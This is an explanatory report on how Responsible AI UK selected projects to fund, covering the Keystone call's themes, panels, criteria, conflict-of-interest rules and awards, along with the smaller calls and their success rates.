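RAi UK uses panels of its own leaders and outside experts to choose which projects to fund. Its largest competition, the Keystone call of 2023-24, offered up to £10 million for three to five research projects. RAi UK led the call on UKRI's behalf, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*. RAi UK had its own people on both panels, and UKRI had representatives on the final one.

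### Choosing the themes

RAi UK spent about four months consulting on what the call should cover. Between June and October 2023 it discussed possible topics at its public meetings in the four nations and at 22 roundtables. It also took comments from its Strategy Group and from other "key members of the UK AI community", whom it did not name. RAi UK then settled on three themes:

- organisations and economies: how to use AI responsibly in particular sectors, such as healthcare and the justice system, and how to retrain workers
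- harms and benefits: how to deal with problems such as bias and loss of privacy, including through testing and auditing
- law, governance and regulation: what the UK can contribute to the international debate about rules for AI.

Every bid had to address at least one theme. People outside the programme could therefore influence the subject of the competition before it opened, though RAi UK made the final choice.

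### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | RAi UK publishes an outline with the main dates and the size of awards |
| 30 November | RAi UK publishes the full call |
| 11 December | Briefing webinar |
| 15 December | Deadline for expressions of interest |
| 5 January 2024 | RAi UK tells applicants whether they can submit a full proposal |
| 16 February | Deadline for full proposals |
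| 16 March | Last date for detailed budgets |
| 1 May | Projects start |

Applicants had 15 days between the full call and the first deadline, so teams that had seen the outline or already knew each other had an advantage. Those invited to continue then had six weeks to write a full proposal. RAi UK gave university research offices an extra month to approve the detailed budget, as long as the total stayed within the maximum stated in February. The timetable left under 11 weeks between the proposal deadline and the start date to complete peer review, make the final decision and arrange contracts.

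### The two panels

The sift panel read the expressions of interest and picked the bids most likely to meet the aims of the call. Only these bids could go on to peer review. The panel consisted of senior RAi UK leaders and independent representatives of other initiatives, including international centres.

Full proposals that met the assessment criteria went to expert reviewers from "across the RAI community". The final panel then considered the proposals and reviews and selected the winners. Its members came from the core RAi UK team, from outside the consortium and from UKRI.

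RAi UK promised to follow UKRI's principles of peer review, but did not say in the call how many seats each group would have or whether UKRI's representatives could vote. It did not name the panel members in the call or the award announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the independent members were in the majority.

### What the panel looked for

RAi UK put the criteria in order of importance but did not publish numerical weights:

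| Criterion | Importance | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Primary | Vision, novelty, ambition and suitable methods |
| Fit with RAi UK's vision and themes | Primary | Benefits for everyday life, work with outside partners, at least one theme |
| National importance | "Secondary major" | Value to UK society, the economy and other research |
| Applicants and partnerships | Secondary | Track record, mix of skills, staff careers |
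| Equality and responsible innovation | Secondary | Plans to build both into the project |
| Resources and management | Secondary | Planning, costs and use of an advisory board |
| Advocacy | Secondary | Promoting RAi UK |

A technically excellent bid could therefore lose marks for a poor fit with the programme. Under the advocacy criterion, RAi UK also judged applicants partly on how well they would promote their funder. This suits a programme that wants to build a network, but it could make award holders more reluctant to criticise RAi UK.

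RAi UK treated projects as ineligible, whatever their other merits, if they lacked a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines or were too applied to involve real ambition or risk. It could also refuse a project if reviewers or panel members raised ethical concerns.

### Why a lower-ranked bid could win

Besides the panel's ranking, RAi UK considered the "nature of the projects" and aimed to fund at least one under each theme. It also wanted a balance of disciplines and sectors.

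Suppose the three highest-ranked bids all dealt with harms, the fourth with organisations and the seventh with law. The budget covered only about three of the largest grants. A panel that followed the aim strictly would fund the first, fourth and seventh bids and pass over the second and third. A bid that addressed more than one theme would make the choice easier.

RAi UK said it would assess all bids equally, whatever their theme. It balanced the themes afterwards, when it chose between bids that the panel had already ranked. It has not published the ranking, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lower-ranked bid was funded ahead of a higher-ranked one.

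### Conflicts of interest

RAi UK's own investigators, presumably the academics named on its main grant, could not lead a Keystone bid or charge their time to one, but they could join as co-investigators or advisers. The rule did not apply to holders of RAi UK's smaller Impact Accelerator and International Partnerships grants, but they had to explain what their additional time would add.

This prevented RAi UK's leaders from heading the programme's largest grants or using them to pay for their own time. A founding university could still lead a bid and receive money for other staff and overheads, with one of RAi UK's leaders as a co-investigator whose time the grant did not cover.

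Some of those leaders also sat on the panels. Research funders commonly ask panel members to withdraw when a bid from their own university is discussed, and RAi UK may have done so, but its call did not include a withdrawal rule. A member who left during the discussion of a colleague's bid could still affect its chances by marking its rivals, because the panel ranked bids against each other.

### Limits on applicants and conditions after the award

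Each person could appear in only one bid. A university could submit any number of expressions of interest under different leaders, but RAi UK would invite only one to go further. Colleagues at a large university were therefore competing with each other at this stage. RAi UK said it wanted to bring a wider range of researchers into the field, and applicants did not need existing contacts in the programme.

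The lead applicant had to live in the UK and normally hold a post at lecturer level or above, a longer fixed-term contract, or a senior fellowship. Researchers on postdoctoral fellowships could not lead.

Winners had to reserve 20% of their funding and research time for joint work with RAi UK, other Keystone projects and other AI programmes funded by UKRI. For a £3.5 million grant, that comes to £700,000. The teams decide on this work during the project, so RAi UK keeps some influence over the research after making an award. It also has a seat on each project's advisory board.

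Projects have fixed start and end dates, and RAi UK does not allow extensions. A project's spending must stay within 5% of its yearly plan, and the project loses any money it doesn't spend. Teams report at the start, middle and end, then send a final report to the Executive Management Team within a month of finishing. A project that began on 1 May 2024 and ran for the full 47 months would end on 31 March 2028, the same day as RAi UK's own grant, so its final report could arrive after the programme had closed.

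### The Keystone awards

The results came out on 8 May 2024, a week after the official start date, in the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). RAi UK made three awards, the fewest it had planned:

| Project | Subject | Lead university and academic | Sum | Closest theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBabLE Futures | Uncertain AI outputs in policing and the courts | Northumbria, Marion Oswald | Nearly £3.5m | Law, governance and regulation |
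| AdSoLve | Limits of language models in medicine and law | Queen Mary University of London, Maria Liakata | About £3.5m | Organisations and economies |
| PHAWM | Auditing of AI by people without technical expertise | Glasgow, Simone Stumpf | £3.5m | Harms and benefits |

The announcement did not assign the projects to themes, so the last column is an inference from the wording of the call. PHAWM is the clearest match, because RAi UK had named auditing under harms and benefits. AdSoLve could also belong under that theme. PROBabLE Futures is the loosest match, because RAi UK had asked for work on regulation in an international context and this project is mainly about the British justice system. It would also fit the theme on organisations, for which RAi UK had given the justice system as an example. RAi UK can reasonably claim to have covered all three themes, but international regulation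 received the least attention.

The awards total £10.5 million, slightly more than the £10 million advertised. RAi UK's limit of £3.5 million per project applied to the grant, which covers 80% of a project's full economic cost, so the £10.5 million is probably the funder's share. If so, the full cost would be about £13.1 million.

Of the three lead universities, only Glasgow is a founder of RAi UK, but people from RAi UK are involved in the other two projects. RAi UK lists Muffy Calder, its skills chair, on the PROBabLE Futures team. Aislinn Bergin, one of its Nottingham researchers, is a co-investigator on AdSoLve. The rules allowed RAi UK's leaders to take part in projects, and there is no public record of whether Calder had a role in the funding decisions.

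All three project leaders are women. Elvira Perez Vallejos, the equities chair, wrote that gender was not directly a factor in choosing them and credited the programme's equality work with attracting a diverse group of applicants.

By late 2025 the projects had begun to produce results, according to RAi UK. PHAWM had released the first version of its auditing tools. AdSoLve had tested its toolkit in three NHS trusts and reported a 15% reduction in the demographic bias it identified in diagnostic AI. PROBabLE Futures had given evidence to several government bodies and produced a checklist for police use of AI.

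### The satellite projects

UKRI's extra £4 million also paid for two "satellite" projects. Public Voices in AI received £750,000 to bring public opinion into AI research and policy. Helen Kennedy of the University of Sheffield leads the project, which involves the Digital Good Network, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Productivity Institute received £650,000 for the second project, a study led by Diane Coyle on how responsible AI could support economic growth.

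Neither project appears to have come from an open RAi UK call. The announcements omit who selected them and whether other teams could compete. Public Voices in AI then ran its own competition, sharing up to £195,000 among four projects led by or working with underrepresented communities.

The two satellite grants total £1.4 million, which leaves £2.6 million of the extra £4 million. UKRI said the extra money would also support the Keystone projects, but it also said the £10.5 million for those projects came from RAi UK's original allocation. It did not explain how the remaining £2.6 million would be used.

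### The coordinating project

Joel Fischer's Coordinating Keystone, despite its name, did not go through the Keystone competition. None of the six funding calls listed on RAi UK's website covers it. UKRI had suggested that the leadership team keep part of the main grant for its own research, so the project probably came out of the original bid. RAi UK has not described a separate selection process for the project or given its budget. Fischer was research chair at the time and also led the division that ran the first calls.

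RAi UK develops the studies within this project mainly through sandpits. At the first, in June 2024, researchers from across the programme designed work on robots in healthcare, artists' stories about AI, and ways to make AI outputs more culturally sensitive. That September, RAi UK planned a four-day sandpit with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and it later reported two joint projects with the centre.

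By 2025 RAi UK had renamed this research the Cornerstone Projects, and its postdoctoral researchers were leading the studies. RAi UK does not say who decides which sandpit ideas are funded. The sandpit format can exclude people because it demands several days of intensive work, and RAi UK was reviewing it in 2025 after feedback about equality and inclusion.

### The smaller calls

Five other calls offered less money and had simpler procedures:

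| Call | Size of award | Awards | Who could apply | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Accelerator, July-September 2023 | Up to £300,000 | 7 | Organisations eligible for UKRI funding; businesses could co-lead | RAi UK team, academics, industry partners and wider network |
| International Partnerships, July-November 2023 | £20,000 to £100,000 | 11 | Researchers at eligible research organisations | Same mix |
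| Skills, April-June 2024 | Not given in annual reports | 6 | Not given in annual reports | Not given in annual reports |
| Enterprise Fellowships, October-November 2024 | Not given in annual reports | 3 | University-based researchers | Not given in annual reports |
| Collaboration Grants, October-November 2025 | Normally up to £20,000; £50,000 in exceptional cases | 11 | UK research organisations, including some NHS bodies | Experts from RAi UK's network |

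The Impact Accelerator helped teams put existing research into practice. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK impact accelerator round one* offered five to ten grants lasting up to 18 months. The budget was £1.5 million, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Responsible AI UK Impact Accelerator Call* (2023), but the University of Southampton later put the awards at £1.8 million. The higher figure may be the full economic cost, since £1.5 million in grants would support projects costing almost £1.9 million. The University of Oxford's *Responsible AI UK funds work on Responsible Innovation* describes one award to a team led by Oxford, with Nottingham, Warwick and Swansea among its partners. Perez Vallejos was on that team.

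RAi UK (2023) set aside £1 million for International Partnerships and accepted bids in three monthly rounds, promising an answer within four weeks. Teams with a project ready could apply at once, while others had time to develop their ideas.

RAi UK's *Impact Proposal Form* (2023) and *International Partnerships Proposal Form* (2023) both list industry partners among the panel members. Companies could therefore have a more direct say over these awards than the Industry Advisory Board has over the programme's spending. Neither list mentions UKRI representatives.

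Founding universities did well in the International Partnerships call, which attracted bids from more than 40 universities and other organisations. Going by the project descriptions in the 2023-24 report, Southampton won three of the 11 awards, and Nottingham, King's College London and UCL won one each. A seventh went to a partnership between the TAS Hub and the University of Texas at Austin, whose team included Fischer and Kate Devlin. These universities may have submitted many of the bids or simply the best ones, so the results don't prove favouritism. But without the names of panel members and a record of who withdrew, applicants can't check whether the process was fair.

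The Skills call funded free teaching materials for groups such as school pupils, lawyers and young refugees. The Enterprise Fellowships were for researchers who wanted to turn their work into a business. RAi UK judged their applications on innovation, commercial prospects, ambition, responsible use of AI and feasibility. The three fellows are developing a tool to predict dementia, a system that explains failures in autonomous machines, and software to reduce waste in banana processing.

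The Collaboration Grants paid for travel, events and short joint projects. RAi UK's *Collaboration Grants (Round 1)* (2025) allowed businesses, charities and government bodies to receive money as part of a team but not to lead one. The main criteria were quality and fit with the call, and RAi UK (2025) again said it would consider both the ranking and the nature of the projects. Unsuccessful applicants received only general feedback.

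RAi UK (2026) announced 11 awards on 26 January 2026, worth close to £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each on average. The standard end date was 31 March, nine weeks later, although applicants were due to hear the outcome in mid-December. The winners included two universities represented in RAi UK's leadership, Southampton and the Open University. This call did not include the Keystone rule on RAi UK's own investigators.

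### Success rates and total awards

International Partnerships is the only call with a published number of bids that can be compared directly with its awards. RAi UK funded 11 of the 78 proposals it received for that call, or 14%.

RAi UK received more than 370 applications across all its schemes in the first year. If that total covers only the 23 research projects, about 6% succeeded, or slightly more if it also includes the Skills call. More than 290 of the applications were for schemes other than International Partnerships, so the Impact Accelerator and Keystone calls were probably much harder to win. RAi UK's annual reports do not show how many teams entered the Keystone sift or how many it invited to submit full proposals.

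RAi UK also reported distributing £14.6 million in its first year, which is close to the sum of the Keystone awards (£10.5 million), the Impact Accelerator (£1.8 million), the satellite projects (£1.4 million) and the International Partnerships budget (£1 million). It separately said it had deployed "over £17 million", and skills projects and in-house research may account for the difference. RAi UK still gave the £17 million figure in January 2026, after it had awarded the Enterprise Fellowships and Collaboration Grants.
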